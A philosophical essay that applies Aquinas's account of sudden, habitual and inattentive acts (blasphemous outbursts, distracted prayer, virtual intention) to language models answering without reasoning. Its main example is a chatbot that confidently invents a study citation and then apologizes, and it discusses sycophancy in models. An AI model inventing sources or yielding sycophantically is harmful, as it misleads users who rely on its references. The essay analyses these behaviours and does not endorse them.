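De Haan classes the urge that Libet timed as an act of a man rather than a choice, because it came over the subject much as an urge to yawn does. The subject had made his choice earlier, when he agreed to take part, and he was carrying it out throughout by watching the clock, waiting for an urge and trying to be spontaneous. De Haan suggests that one of these standing intentions may have caused the readiness potential, a possibility that the experiments did not control for.

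This is more convincing about the urge than about the movement. A subject who feels the urge and flexes her wrist can say that she did it because the experimenter asked her to, and she could have kept still. The flexing therefore seems voluntary, and only its exact timing lacks a reason. Aquinas's remark about trivial matters fits the timing well, because it made no difference whether she moved now or two seconds later.

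If De Haan's argument succeeds, it shows only that the experiments do not test the Thomist account of action, and it gives no reason to believe that account. Anscombe's test is also hard to apply, because people can sincerely give reasons that had nothing to do with what they did.

### What a sudden act shows about a person

*Taking Nature Graciously*, an article on the Thomist view of habits, quotes the saying that "habit both shows and makes the man". Aquinas thinks habit shows what a person is like most clearly when he has no time to prepare.

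In question 109, article 8, of the *Prima Secundae*, Aquinas asks whether a person without God's grace can avoid sin. Following Aristotle, he says that when people act suddenly, they act from an end they already have in view and a habit they already have. With forethought they can act against both, but nobody can always think ahead, so everyone eventually acts from that end and habit.

Suppose a customer hands a fifty, mistaking it for a five, to a shopkeeper who cares more about money than honesty. On a quiet morning he may think about his reputation and call her back, but on a busy Saturday he puts the note straight into the till without thinking.

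Aquinas discusses virtuous acts of this kind in question 123, article 9, of the *Secunda Secundae*, where he asks whether courage is about sudden dangers. He says it is not as far as choice is concerned, because a brave person prefers to think about dangers in advance, when an expected blow is easier to bear. But he says the habit of courage shows chiefly in sudden dangers. If someone acts bravely with no warning, this is very strong evidence that courage is firmly rooted in him. A person who lacks the habit can also face danger, but he may need a long time to prepare.

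A man who runs into a burning house when he hears a scream gives better evidence of courage than one who stands outside for ten minutes talking himself into it. The second man may deserve just as much praise, and perhaps more if he was more frightened.

An act done without deliberation can likewise deserve less blame and still be good evidence of a person's character. Suppose a woman tells her brother that she has been promoted, and he says "Did nobody else apply?" before he has thought. He is less to blame than if he had planned the remark, because his reason had little chance to stop it. But she has probably learned more about his envy from it than she would have from a speech of congratulation.

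Aquinas similarly separates guilt from evidence when he discusses passion in *Of The Cause Of Sin, On The Part Of The Sensitive Appetite*. A passion that comes before a choice and sways the will makes the act less voluntary, and so lessens the sin. A passion that follows from an intense act of will is a sign of how strongly the person wills what he is doing, and does not lessen the sin. A man's fury while he hits someone may therefore partly excuse him if it came before his decision, or count as evidence against him if it came after.

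A sudden act is still imperfect evidence. The brother may have been up all night with a sick child, and one sour remark does not establish a habit. Prümmer and colleagues also accept a penitent's plea that he would certainly never have done it if he had thought seriously beforehand. This treats what a man does after reflection as the better guide to his character, whereas Aquinas's thesis suggests that reflection may hide it. Both views can be right about the same man. The brother may be disposed to envy, as his remark suggests, and still have a settled will not to act on it, as his phone call an hour later to apologize suggests.

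Aquinas also seems to use "sudden" in two senses. In the first, a sudden movement happens before deliberating reason can intervene, and he never counts it as a mortal sin. In his discussion of passion, he denies that a person who acts on passion and commits a sinful deed acts suddenly in this sense, and he remarks that people commit many murders and adulteries through passion. In question 109, however, he says that a person without grace may well sin mortally in sudden matters. He probably means there that the person has had no time to prepare but still has a moment in which he could refuse, as the shopkeeper does with the fifty in his hand.

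### Answering for an act one can no longer control

In the part of the *Ethics* on which Aquinas comments, Aristotle ordinarily judges whether an act is voluntary by reference to the time when the person did it. This rule is too lenient toward a man who breaks a window when he is too drunk to know what he is doing, because it implies that he did not break it voluntarily.

In *Of The Cause Of Sin, On The Part Of The Sensitive Appetite*, Aquinas distinguishes an act that is voluntary in itself from one that is voluntary in its cause. An act is voluntary in its cause when the person wills the cause but not the effect. If someone deliberately gets drunk, whatever he does because he is drunk is voluntary in this sense. Aquinas says the same of anger or love so strong that it takes away the use of reason. If the man willingly brought the passion on, his act is a sin, but if an illness brought it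 on, he is completely excused.

"Whatever he does" is too broad if taken literally, since a drunk may do things that no one could have expected. Moral theologians usually set three conditions before they hold someone responsible for a bad result that he did not will in itself:

- He foresaw the result, at least in a general way, or he could and should have foreseen it.
- He was able to avoid the cause.
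- He had a duty to avoid the cause because of that result.

A man who knows he starts fights when he drinks, and who goes to a bar anyway, meets all three conditions. His friend, whose orange juice someone has secretly mixed with vodka, meets none of them. The third condition, a duty to avoid the effect, makes the difference in more ordinary cases. A woman takes allergy pills that she knows will make her drowsy and dull at dinner. She could skip them, but she has no duty to spend the evening sneezing in order to be good company. If she plans to drive home, she does have a duty to stay alert, and an accident caused by her drowsiness would be voluntary in its cause.

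It is often hard to say whether there was a duty. The manuals that Pardo (2008) discusses in *Analysis of the moral act* instead set out when a person may act even though something bad will follow. The action itself must be good or indifferent, the bad result must not follow directly from it, the person must have a good purpose, and the good effect must be in proportion to the bad one. Pardo thinks these rules are correct but complains that they rest on the moralists' good sense rather than on an account of action, and that "nobody knows for sure why they are there."

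*Christian Moral Principles* distinguishes accepting a foreseen side effect from choosing to bring something about, but adds that responsibility for the side effect can be just as serious.

Suppose two men know that drink makes them violent, and they get equally drunk. One meets an old enemy on the way home and breaks his jaw, while the other falls asleep on a bench. If the fault lies in the drinking, as the doctrine implies, the two seem about equally guilty, though only one has hurt anybody. The second man took the same risk and was lucky, so this conclusion is not absurd, but it goes against how most people assign blame.

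The harpist controls her playing the whole time and can stop partway through a measure, whereas the drunk had control only at the beginning of the evening.

### The man who swears without noticing

Moral theologians often discuss a man who swears from habit, carelessly using God's name in oaths and curses, which they consider a sin. Suppose two men do this a dozen times a day and seldom notice.

One man knows he has a habit of swearing and has never tried to break it. He can foresee that he will swear again, he could take steps to prevent it, and he ought to. His oaths are therefore voluntary in their cause, even when he does not notice them. Another man regrets the same habit. He has asked his wife to correct him and makes a real effort to stop, but the words still slip out when he hits his thumb with a hammer. Theologians generally do not count these slips as sins, as long as he keeps trying.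 If he notices the word coming and says it anyway, the oath is voluntary in itself and he is responsible for it.

The two men may swear in the same words, at the same speed and with the same inattention, so an observer could tell them apart only by knowing what each had done about his habit beforehand.

Simon's description of a pure routine fits the second man's slips well, because they involve neither choice nor intention. They show that the old disposition survives, but they are poor evidence of what he now wants. The theologians ask him only for a reasonable effort, and what counts as reasonable is a matter of judgment. A man who resolves to stop swearing and forgets his resolution within two days is more like the first man than the second.

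## Words spoken without attention to their meaning

The habitual swearer knows what his oaths mean, but he isn't thinking about their meaning when he says them. This happens more easily in speech than in most acts, because a person can pronounce a whole sentence correctly while thinking about something else. Aquinas considers inattention in blasphemy, false oaths, prayer and the words of the sacraments, and his treatment of it varies. He holds that inattention largely excuses a man who blurts out a blasphemy, but that a baptism is still valid if the minister's mind wanders as he says the words.

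### Outbursts and slips of the tongue

Blasphemy is speech that insults God, and Aquinas considers it a mortal kind of sin. An objector in the *Summa* article *Whether blasphemy is always a mortal sin* argues that sins committed without deliberation are not mortal, which is why first movements are not mortal sins.

Aquinas answers that a person can blaspheme without deliberation in two ways. In the first, sudden passion may make him blurt out words that his imagination suggests without attending to their meaning. Aquinas considers such an outburst only venial, and he does not count it as blasphemy in the strict sense. In the second, the speaker notices what the words mean and that they are blasphemous, and he sins mortally, like someone who in sudden anger kills the man sitting beside him.

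Suppose a farmer watches hail flatten his wheat and shouts that God is a thief. If the phrase simply came out, as "damn" might have, his sin is small. If he noticed what the words meant as he said them, he has blasphemed. He did not deliberate in either case, so the only difference is whether he noticed the meaning. Presumably noticing it gave him a chance to stop, so his outburst was not sudden in the sense that makes an otherwise mortal sin venial.

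An outburst spoken without attention to its meaning comes from the imagination, as absent-minded beard-stroking does. But a disorderly passion sets it off, which is probably why Aquinas still counts it as a sin.

Inattention also changes what kind of act the outburst is. A tourist who repeats a foreign phrase without knowing it is an insult makes the sounds of an insult without intending to insult anyone.

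Perjury is a lie that a person confirms by an oath. Aquinas considers someone who swears falsely by a slip of the tongue. If the speaker notices that he is swearing and that what he swears is false, the slip does not excuse him from mortal sin. If he does not notice, he seems not to have intended to swear, and so he has not committed perjury.

This test requires the speaker to notice both that he is swearing and that what he says is false, but he may notice only one of these. A shopper haggling over a lamp says "I swear to God I've only got twenty", knowing that he has fifty but not noticing that he has sworn. A witness in court swears that she saw the accused on Tuesday, having confused it with Wednesday. Aquinas's explanation covers the shopper, who lied but did not intend to swear, but it does not cover the witness, who did intend to. Elsewhere, however, Aquinas says that someone who swears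 to a falsehood he believes is less of a perjurer than someone who swears to a truth he disbelieves. He cites Augustine's remark that the tongue is guilty only if the mind is.

A man who swears falsely as a joke cannot be excused for inattention. Aquinas thinks he is in a way more irreverent than other perjurers, presumably because he knows what an oath is and still treats it as a joke.

### Prayer while the mind wanders

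Inattention can cancel an oath, but if it also canceled a prayer, hardly anyone would have prayed. In *Attentio infima*, a study of attention in prayer, Dubouclez (2024) recounts a story about Bernardino de Busti, a fifteenth-century preacher who promised his mule to a peasant if the man could say the Our Father without letting his mind wander. The peasant stopped partway through to ask whether he would get the saddle too.

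In question 83, article 13, of the *Secunda Secundae*, Aquinas asks whether prayer has to be attentive. An objector compares a distracted prayer to talking to a man without paying attention to what one is saying, which looks like mockery. Aquinas replies that attention always makes prayer better, but whether prayer can do without it depends on the effect in question. He distinguishes three effects:

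- Prayer merits, meaning that it deserves a reward from God, as any act done out of charity does.
- It can obtain what the person asks for.
- It refreshes the mind while the person is praying.

Only the refreshment requires attention throughout the prayer. The intention with which a person began to pray is enough for merit and for obtaining what they ask. A woman who recites a psalm while worrying about her leaking roof may still have prayed, but she probably won't feel any calmer afterward. If she never intended to pray, she neither merits nor obtains anything by her words.

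Aquinas also holds that someone who purposely lets her mind wander during prayer sins and loses the fruit of the prayer. She does neither if her mind drifts against her intention, because human weakness makes it impossible to keep the mind raised to God for long.

Aquinas says that a person praying aloud can attend to the words, so that she pronounces them correctly, to their meaning, or to God and the thing she is praying for. He says that even very simple people can attend to God, sometimes so intensely that they forget everything else.

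A person may therefore ignore the meaning of her words because her attention is on something better. The sixteenth-century canon lawyer Martín de Azpilcueta, known as Navarrus, thought many uneducated people attend to the Our Father better than the most learned do. According to Dubouclez, his reason was that the uneducated neither weigh each word nor understand what the words signify. A grandmother who says a Latin prayer she cannot translate, with her mind on God and her sick grandson, is not distracted in the way the woman with the leaking roof is.

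Aquinas gives a fuller explanation in his early commentary on Lombard's *Sentences*. When a man throws a stone, his hand stops moving it once he lets go, but the force of the throw lasts as long as the stone flies. In the same way, the force (*virtus*) of a person's attention can continue after he has stopped actually attending. Later writers called this virtual attention. But Aquinas adds that the mind may stray so far that the force of the first intention disappears completely, so he advises people to call their hearts back often.

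*Vocal and Mental Prayer* is more lenient on this point. It describes the intention to pray as lasting as long as the words and gestures continue, so a person who keeps reciting would still have the intention no matter how much her mind wanders.

Theologians also disagreed about how much deliberate distraction was permissible. Durand of Saint-Pourçain, who wrote a generation or two after Aquinas, held that a cleric who deliberately thinks about something else during his prescribed prayers sins only venially, because the Church does not judge inner acts. But if he paints or writes while reciting, he sins mortally, because prayer is no longer the main thing he is doing. Suárez denied that deliberately inattentive recitation could satisfy the duty to pray. But he did not demand perfect concentration, since then no one could pray while getting dressed without sinning.

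Suárez's test is whether a person begins with the will to be attentive and does not take it back, either openly or through willful neglect. He admitted that wanting to be attentive is not the same as being attentive, but thought it was the only human means of staying so. His account is closer to perseverance than to the flight of a stone. It also explains why deliberate wandering differs from involuntary wandering, since a person who lets her mind wander on purpose has given up the will to attend.

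### The traveler and the four kinds of intention

Aquinas's best-known example of an intention that outlasts attention is a traveler, who does not have to think of his destination at every step. The example comes from question 1, article 6, of the *Prima Secundae*, where Aquinas argues that people want everything they want for the sake of an ultimate end, or final good. One objection is that nobody directs an act to an end without thinking of that end, and people do not always think of their ultimate end. Aquinas replies that the force of the first intention remains in every later desire.

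Penner (2018), in *Four Kinds of Intention*, finds two claims in this reply. The negative claim is that a person can act for an end without thinking of it at the time, which the example of the traveler shows clearly. The positive claim is that an earlier intention still influences the act. Penner finds this plausible for the traveler but less plausible for every human act, since people often act without ever having considered how their acts lead to an ultimate end.

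Later theologians divided intention into four kinds, and Suárez did much to make the division standard:

- An intention is actual if the person is thinking of the end and willing it as she acts.
- It is virtual if she is no longer thinking of the end, but her earlier intention still produces what she does.
- It is habitual if she once formed the intention and never took it back, but it has no influence on her present act.
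- It is interpretative if she has not formed the intention but would do so if she thought of the end.

Penner quotes an example from a nineteenth-century textbook by Charles Coppens. A father sends his boy to help a poor family. The boy sets out thinking of the errand, so his intention is actual. Then his mind turns to other things, but he keeps to the right road because of what he set out to do, so his intention is now virtual. He stops for hours at a friend's house, where the errand has no influence on him but he has not given it up, so his intention is only habitual. When he arrives, he finds the family so badly off that he gives them more money than his father told him to, confident that his father would approve. The larger gift follows his father's interpretative intention.

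A person with an actual intention must be aware of the end, but need not be aware of the intention itself. A woman looking for her keys is thinking about the keys, and need not also think "I intend to find my keys."

Virtual intention needs a more exact definition. From Suárez, Penner derives five conditions, which are jointly enough for a person to do an act *A* with a virtual intention of an end *E*:

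1. She actually intended *E* at some time before doing *A*.
2. She no longer actually intends *E* when she does *A*.
3. She has not retracted the earlier intention.
4. Some force from that intention remains.
5. That force gives rise to *A*.

The fifth condition is necessary because people have many unretracted intentions at once. A man may have resolved both to lose weight and to visit his mother on Sundays. If he walks to her house only because it is Sunday and she lives nearby, he isn't walking to lose weight, even though the walk will help.

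This remaining force proved difficult to identify. The fifteenth-century theologian Gabriel Biel held that the will cannot go on acting without an accompanying act of the intellect, and Penner thinks that Suárez agreed. On this view, the intention itself cannot stay in the will while the mind thinks of something else, so Suárez looked for the force outside the will. His preferred answer was that the powers that carry out an act stay applied to it, with each movement prompting the next. Sleep interrupts this sequence. If a doctor decides one evening to make a medicine for his patients, and the next morning gathers the herbs without thinking of the patients, no chain of movements connects the two days. Memory would explain this case better, and Suárez suggests elsewhere that it plays a part in virtual intention.

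Suárez also thought that a person performing a sacrament distractedly must still have some actual attention to the outward action, though it is too faint to notice at the time or remember afterward. Such attention would explain why a distracted priest usually keeps his place in the text. But since nobody can observe it in himself, the only evidence for it is that the action continues.

A dispute between Suárez and Navarrus shows why the difference between virtual and habitual intention matters. Navarrus said that a man who picks up his breviary, the book of a cleric's daily prayers, has enough intention to pray if he would say he meant to pray when asked what he was doing. This resembles Anscombe's "Why?" test. Suárez objected that the answer may reveal only a habitual intention. The man may give it because he always prays at this hour, without having decided anything. Suárez requires a virtual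 intention to include an earlier act of will from which the present act in fact follows. De Haan's proviso about made-up reasons serves a similar purpose.

Suárez had still less confidence in interpretative intention, and Penner finds three incompatible accounts of it in Suárez's works. In one, a person interpretatively intends whatever her end naturally leads to. An atheist who acts justly therefore acts for God's sake, because justice is naturally directed to God. On the account in the list above, she does not, since she would refuse to direct her act to God if she thought of doing so. The textbooks mostly adopted this conditional account, but Suárez denied that such an intention was enough to make an act good, partly because only God could know what the person would have done.

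### The distracted priest and the drunk one

When a priest baptizes a child, he has to say certain words, and Catholic theologians hold that he must also intend to do what the Church does. In question 64, article 8, of the *Tertia Pars*, Aquinas considers a priest who is thinking about something else. He says that this priest has no actual intention but does have a habitual one, which is enough. If the priest came to the font intending to baptize and then became distracted, the baptism is valid because of his original intention. Aquinas adds that a priest should take great care to have an actual intention.

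The word "habitual" is confusing here because its later definition is different. *On the Intention Required in the Minister of the Sacraments*, from the Catholic broadcaster EWTN, defines a habitual intention as one that has no influence on the present act, which is therefore not a human act. It attributes this kind of intention to someone who is drunk or hypnotized. The priest thinking about lunch is still baptizing because he set out to baptize, so his intention is virtual in the later vocabulary. Suárez complained that Aquinas does not distinguish these kinds of intention clearly, and Penner thinks the complaint has some merit.

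Suárez considers a drunk priest who says the words of consecration over some bread. If he got drunk voluntarily, his words are voluntary in their cause and he can be blamed for them. Suárez mentions the view that such a man has an interpretative intention, but denies that this is enough for a sacrament. A person can therefore be responsible for words he did not mean. Penner makes the same point about a man who hits his wife while drunk: if he had no intention, it would be more natural to hold him responsible anyway than to invent a special intention for him.

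Aquinas also holds that the priest acts in the person of the whole Church and that his words express the Church's intention. This suffices for the sacrament unless the priest or the recipient outwardly expresses a contrary intention. The parents can therefore trust the baptism even though they cannot know what the priest is thinking. The words he says have a purpose that he did not devise and need not have in mind as he speaks. Later theologians also required the priest to have an intention of his own that still influenced what he did, so the drunk priest's words are not effective merely because they express the Church's intention.

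### Separating attention from intention

These cases depend on whether the speaker attends to the meaning of his words as he says them, and on whether an earlier intention still governs them. Either can be present without the other, as with the farmer who notices his blasphemy but had not planned it, and the distracted priest who had planned the baptism but is not attending to the words.

Aquinas does not discuss a speaker who inattentively carries out an earlier bad intention, but his principles suggest that the speaker is still culpable. Suppose a man decides on Monday to give his friend a false alibi and rehearses it until he can recite it without thinking. On Thursday he swears to it in court while wondering whether he locked his car. A slip of the tongue excuses someone who did not intend to swear, but this man came to court to swear falsely. His oath is perjury because it belongs to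 his plan, just as each of the traveler's steps belongs to his journey.

| Case | Attends to the meaning? | Does an earlier intention govern the words? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blasphemous outburst, meaning unnoticed | No | No | Venial sin, not blasphemy in the proper sense |
| Blasphemous outburst, meaning noticed | Yes | No | Mortal sin |
| False oath by a slip, unnoticed | No | No | No perjury |
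| False oath by a slip, noticed | Yes | No | Mortal sin |
| Rehearsed false oath, recited absently | No | Yes | Perjury, by extension of Aquinas's principles |
| Attentive prayer | Yes | Yes | Merits, can obtain what the person asks, and refreshes |
| Prayer with an unintended distraction | No | Yes | Merits and can obtain, but does not refresh |
| Recitation with no intention to pray | No | No | Neither merits nor obtains |
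| Baptism by a distracted priest | No | Yes | Valid |
| Consecration by a drunk priest | No | No | No sacrament, according to Suárez |

A lapse of attention matters less when an earlier intention governs a speaker's words, because he has usually considered what he was going to say, or at least why he was going to say it. Without such an intention, he can still make the words his own if he notices their meaning and goes on speaking.

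The grandmother with her Latin prayer is hard to place in the table. She would count as inattentive to the meaning, yet she is thinking of the person she is addressing and what she wants from him. If she recited the same words as an oath in court, her failure to understand them would matter a great deal, because an oath commits the speaker to the truth of a particular statement.

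## The case that direct answers resemble automatic or half-deliberate acts

A chatbot with its reasoning switched off can tell a user at once what to cook with leftover rice, without first making any inquiry. Its reply depends on weights fixed by training, much as a signature depends on years of practice. The reply suits the question and its sentences are in good order, although nothing in the system seems to have attended to either. If the user adds that the rice has been in the fridge for a week, the model may take back its suggestion, like someone who has spoken too soon.

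Human acts with these features are usually automatic, habitual or half-deliberate, and this is the main reason to think direct answers resemble such acts. Several writers have proposed parts of this argument, but no Thomist author seems to have made the full comparison, so the complete argument is constructed here.

### Fast and slow thinking

Psychologists often distinguish fast, intuitive thinking from slow, deliberate thinking. Daniel Kahneman's 2011 book *Thinking, Fast and Slow* made the distinction famous, calling the first kind System 1 and the second System 2. In a standard puzzle that shows the difference, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people immediately think the ball costs 10 cents, and only those who stop to check see that it costs 5.

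Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023), in *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models*, observed that the language models of the time looked like "system 1 thinkers" on the surface, because a model produces each token in a single pass through its network. They wrote 150 new puzzles with traps like the one in the bat-and-ball problem. GPT-3-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from before ChatGPT, gave the tempting wrong answer 80% of the time, compared with 55% for people. ChatGPT-4 never gave it, so not all language models fall for these traps.

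Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, made a similar comparison in his Nobel lecture. *Beyond "Hallucinations"* (2025) quotes him as saying that "AI excels at modelling human intuition rather than human reasoning." *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, calls direct answers "System 1" and step-by-step answers "System 2". But the textbook warns that models only predict tokens. Extra steps may help because each one makes the right answer more probable, rather than because the model solves the problem as a person would.

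The comparison now applies more to direct answers than to language models as such. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) describes most current AI systems as "powerful System 1 engines", but grants that models trained to reason can deliberate without being prompted to.

Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026) tested the comparison on six recent models in *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*. They had 3,600 AI agents shop in a simulated online grocery store, with reasoning either off or set high. Some agents found a product already selected, while others saw a cue about what other people do. On average, high reasoning made the preselected product less influential and the social cue more influential. This suggests that reasoning changes how a model responds to influence and does not simply make it more careful. Halimeh and colleagues claim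 only a similarity in behavior, not that the models have two cognitive systems.

The two systems are controversial even in psychology. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) reports an objection by Keren and Schul that speed, effort and consciousness do not always occur together in experiments, so a process can be fast yet deliberate, or slow yet automatic. A Thomist has a similar objection, because Aquinas treats a harpist's chord, a flash of anger and an absent-minded stroke of the beard quite differently, though all three are fast. Calling a direct answer "System 1" does not settle which of these acts it resembles.

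*Virtuous AI?* (Tabaczek, 2024), the nearest Thomist contribution, asks whether an AI system could have virtues. Tabaczek begins with a deliberately thin definition of a virtue as a stable, reliable disposition to exercise some power in a way that perfects the agent. He thinks AI without consciousness might acquire roughly this kind of disposition through machine learning, and he suggests calling such dispositions "machine" virtues. He denies that AI could have properly human virtues, which he thinks require a human soul. His proposal supports the claim that training can produce something like a habit, but it does not show whether a particular answer resembles a first movement or an inattentive oath.

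### An instant and confidently wrong citation

Suppose a student asks a chatbot for a study on whether chewing gum improves memory. The chatbot's reasoning is turned off, and it has no search tool. It immediately names two authors, a year, an article title and a journal. The authors are real psychologists and the journal exists, but nobody wrote the article. When the student asks whether the reference is real, the chatbot apologizes and says it cannot confirm it.

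A librarian given the same request might perform something close to a complete human act. *Human Acts* says such an act includes five acts of the will: a first wish for the end, a firm intention of it, consent to suitable means, a choice among them, and joy when the end is attained. An act of the intellect comes before each. The librarian wants to help, searches the catalog, finds three suitable studies, picks one and is pleased to hand it over. The direct answer has no visible stages like these, so it makes sense to compare it with lesser kinds of act.

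Producing a citation directly has a little in common with stroking one's beard, since it is directed toward a complete reference in the usual format without any prior inquiry. But unlike an absent-minded stroke of the beard, the citation responds to a question, has the right subject and form, and can still be wrong. The "Great question!" that some chatbots put at the start of a reply is closer to stroking one's beard, since hardly anyone would miss it.

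A first movement is closer to a direct answer, because it responds to something before judgment. The student's question prompts the citation somewhat as an insult prompts anger. However, a model shows no sign of having an appetite, and Aquinas counts a flash of desire as voluntary only because the human appetite is joined to reason and can obey it.

Part of this difficulty does not arise in his example of the believer who rejects the resurrection before he can recall that God has revealed it, because that movement occurs in reason itself. Something like the believer's lapse can happen in a language model. *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models* (Hagendorff and Fabi, 2023), an earlier version of the puzzle study, asked GPT-3 where whales have their gills. It placed them on the sides of the head, just behind the blowholes. The researchers then confirmed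 with separate questions that the model had the knowledge it needed to spot the mistake in each trick question, but this knowledge had no effect on its answer about whales.

The insulted man and the model differ in what happens after the first reaction. The man feels angry before he says anything, so he may still hold his tongue. A direct answer has no such private stage, because the first tokens of the false reference are already part of the reply. The man may also have second thoughts without being prompted. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* points out that a model does not go on working through its representations between queries, so if the student never asks about the reference, the model will not later realize that it made the article up.

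One could call the citation semi-deliberate because the model got the subject and format right but did not take account of whether the article existed. Similarly, the woman telling a funny story at dinner was only dimly aware that it would embarrass her friend. The apology also fits, since Prümmer and colleagues list immediate regret as a sign of imperfect consent.

But responding to part of a question is not the same as being partly aware of it. A vending machine responds to a coin's shape but not its date, and nobody considers it partly aware of the coin. The apology is also weak evidence, since a confessor would want to know whether the penitent was sorry before anyone raised the subject. Halimeh and colleagues describe sycophancy, the tendency of models trained on human feedback to conform to what a user has said. A model with this tendency might apologize just as readily for a good reference.

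Skilled habit is the best match for most of the citation. In *On the Virtues in General*, Aquinas says that without a habit to incline us to one course, we would have to make an inquiry every time we acted. Training appears to spare a model this inquiry too. When Hagendorff and colleagues told ChatGPT-4 to give the shortest possible answer and not explain itself, it still solved 88% of the puzzles, down from 95%. They compare this with the well-developed intuition of people who have met similar problems before. They also improved GPT-3's accuracy by showing it solved examples. On one type of puzzle, its accuracy rose from 2% to 92% after two examples, while on puzzles like the bat and ball it needed 30 examples to go from 0% to 78%. These gains came from text in the prompt, not from changes to the weights, so they would disappear when the conversation ended, whereas a habit would remain.

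The false citation also looks like a particular failure of skill. A good scholar can format a reference without thinking, because the format is fixed, but checks that the article exists and looks up the year. The model produced the format and the details with equal fluency, like a doctor who writes prescriptions as automatically as she signs her name.

The model still differs from a skilled person in two ways. A harpist can stop when she wills, whereas a model can decline to answer or break off, but whether it does so also seems to depend on its training and the text it is given. The model also made no decision comparable to the harpist's choice to play this piece, although the student decided to ask and the developer decided to offer the service.

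Unattended speech best explains why the assertion is empty. The student takes the reference as a claim that the article exists, but nothing suggests that the model attended to that claim. The citation is therefore false but not a lie, by the reasoning Aquinas applies to a false oath that slips out unnoticed.

People who speak without attention, however, usually repeat something they know by heart, such as a psalm or a curse. The woman worrying about her leaking roof can get through the Our Father, but she would find it hard to compose a plausible reference on an unfamiliar subject, which the model does easily. She is also distracted by the roof, whereas the model had no such distraction from the subject of chewing gum.

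So no single class fits the whole example, because the form of the citation is most like the work of a skilled habit, while its failure is most like the believer's sudden mistake, in which he does not apply relevant knowledge in time.

### Could the model have checked?

For Aquinas, whether a sudden movement is a sin depends partly on whether the person could have prevented it. In question 74, he extends this to mistakes. A failure in the power of knowing is a sin if it is subject to the will, but not if it is entirely outside the will's control, as when someone could not have known better. He also says that sin can exist in any power that the will can move to act or restrain from acting. Applying this to the citation requires finding a will that could have prompted a check.

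If the developer has turned reasoning off, only the developer can turn it on. Similarly, if a user has picked the lowest effort setting, only the user can raise it. People can also prevent reasoning through their prompts. *DynamicMind* (2025) describes a system with a "fast mode", in which a prompt template instructs the model to answer directly without intermediate steps. When Hagendorff and colleagues instructed ChatGPT-4 not to explain, the share of its answers that included written reasoning fell from 84% to zero. People who prevent a model from reasoning cannot fairly complain that it did not check its answer.

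A model that controls how much it reasons is a harder case. Van Duijn and colleagues describe DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which its developers trained by rewarding correct results. It learned to spend more time on some problems by going back over its first approach, although nobody had programmed it to do so. If a model like this gives the student an instant citation, it does so despite having the ability and the opportunity to reason further.

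A model that answers without checking has not necessarily chosen not to check. Something in its processing led it straight to the answer, and that step was as immediate as any direct answer. If we require the model to have deliberated about whether to deliberate, De Haan's regress begins. In a person, the regress ends with a will that already wants something, such as getting the reference right. In the model, it seems to end with a trained disposition to treat some questions as easy. Halimeh and colleagues say that training and configuration typically determine how much a model reasons, whereas people shift between fast and slow thinking as the situation demands. Adaptive settings only narrow this difference.

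More reasoning might not have helped anyway. Without a search tool, the model could not have determined whether the article exists, however long it reasoned. At best, it could have detected that it had little basis for the details and included that in its answer. The confident false reference may therefore have been preventable, even if the model could not have found a true one.

### Each lapse, but not all of them

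Aquinas says that a person can avoid each disorderly movement but not all of them. This can sound like a contradiction, but simple arithmetic shows that it isn't one. Suppose a model with its reasoning on catches 99 of every 100 false citations that it would otherwise give, and that each catch is independent of the others. Any particular false citation is then very likely to be caught. But the chance that it catches all of 1,000 is

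0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004, or about 0.004%.

On average, ten would get through. To have an even chance of catching all 1,000, the model could miss no more than about 7 in every 10,000.

The assumption of independence matters a lot. Suppose instead that the model never catches false citations about medieval music, which make up 1% of all false citations, but catches all the others. About ten in every 1,000 still get through, but this model could not have avoided any of those ten by checking. Aquinas's "each but not all" therefore describes only the first model, although both have the same overall catch rate.

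Aquinas also expects some movements to go unchecked because avoiding one fault can expose a person to another, as happened to the man who turned to science. A model with a limited reasoning budget could have the same problem if it used all its tokens checking the authors' names and had none left to check the journal. Henry of Ghent would reasonably object that a model with enough budget for only one check could not have made both.

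### What a direct answer shows about a model

If a sudden act reveals a person's habits, as the shopkeeper's did on a busy Saturday, a direct answer may reveal a model's trained dispositions. With reasoning off, the model writes no intermediate steps where it could correct its first tendency before answering.

This argument holds even if the model is not responsible for anything. A false citation can be evidence of a tendency to invent sources even if it deserves no blame, just as the brother's sour remark was evidence of envy. Tabaczek's thin definition supports this because it allows a stable disposition without a human will. The tendency to invent sources would not be a virtue, since it makes the model worse at its work, but bad dispositions can be as stable as good ones.

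*Elements of Moral Theology* remarks that a single act neither creates nor destroys a habit. It would also be rash to infer a habit from a single act, such as one citation by a model. A tester could instead ask the model for studies on 500 obscure subjects, with reasoning turned off, and count how many references are real. Hagendorff and colleagues did something similar when they wrote 50 versions of each type of puzzle. GPT-3 could not have memorized these, so its steady preference for the tempting wrong answer is better evidence of a disposition than a mistake on the original bat-and-ball problem would have been.

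The same weights produce both direct answers and reasoning, so direct answers do not show what the model is "really" like underneath its reasoning. In the shopping experiment, high reasoning made agents more responsive to social cues, so reasoning did not simply restrain a tendency that the direct setting had exposed. A direct answer is evidence of how the model tends to answer directly, and a developer who plans to leave reasoning on also needs to test the model that way.

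A critic may object that a model has no stable disposition to reveal, because changing the prompt changes its behavior, whereas an honest person doesn't become dishonest when a question is slightly reworded. Van Duijn and colleagues say that a comma can determine whether a prompting method works, and that a different random seed, the number that fixes the model's random draws, may have a large effect.

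Part of the reply is that a habit, like the just employer's, can lead to different acts in different circumstances. A model that invents references about chewing gum but not about Shakespeare may have one consistent tendency, to guess when its training gave it little information. Some changes of prompt also change the kind of act. When Hagendorff and colleagues told GPT-3 to solve the puzzles with algebra, the share of tempting wrong answers fell from 80% to 29%. But this instruction made the model write out its working, so the drop isn't evidence about direct answers.

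Some evidence also suggests that the tendency persists when the wording changes. In the earlier version of the study, GPT-3 gave the tempting answer to about 87% of the puzzles. The figure was about 73% when Hagendorff and Fabi offered multiple-choice answers, and about 71% when they added "Let's think step by step". They concluded that the tendency was "very robust". That seems fair for these two changes, although the result with algebra shows that a better-chosen instruction could weaken it considerably.

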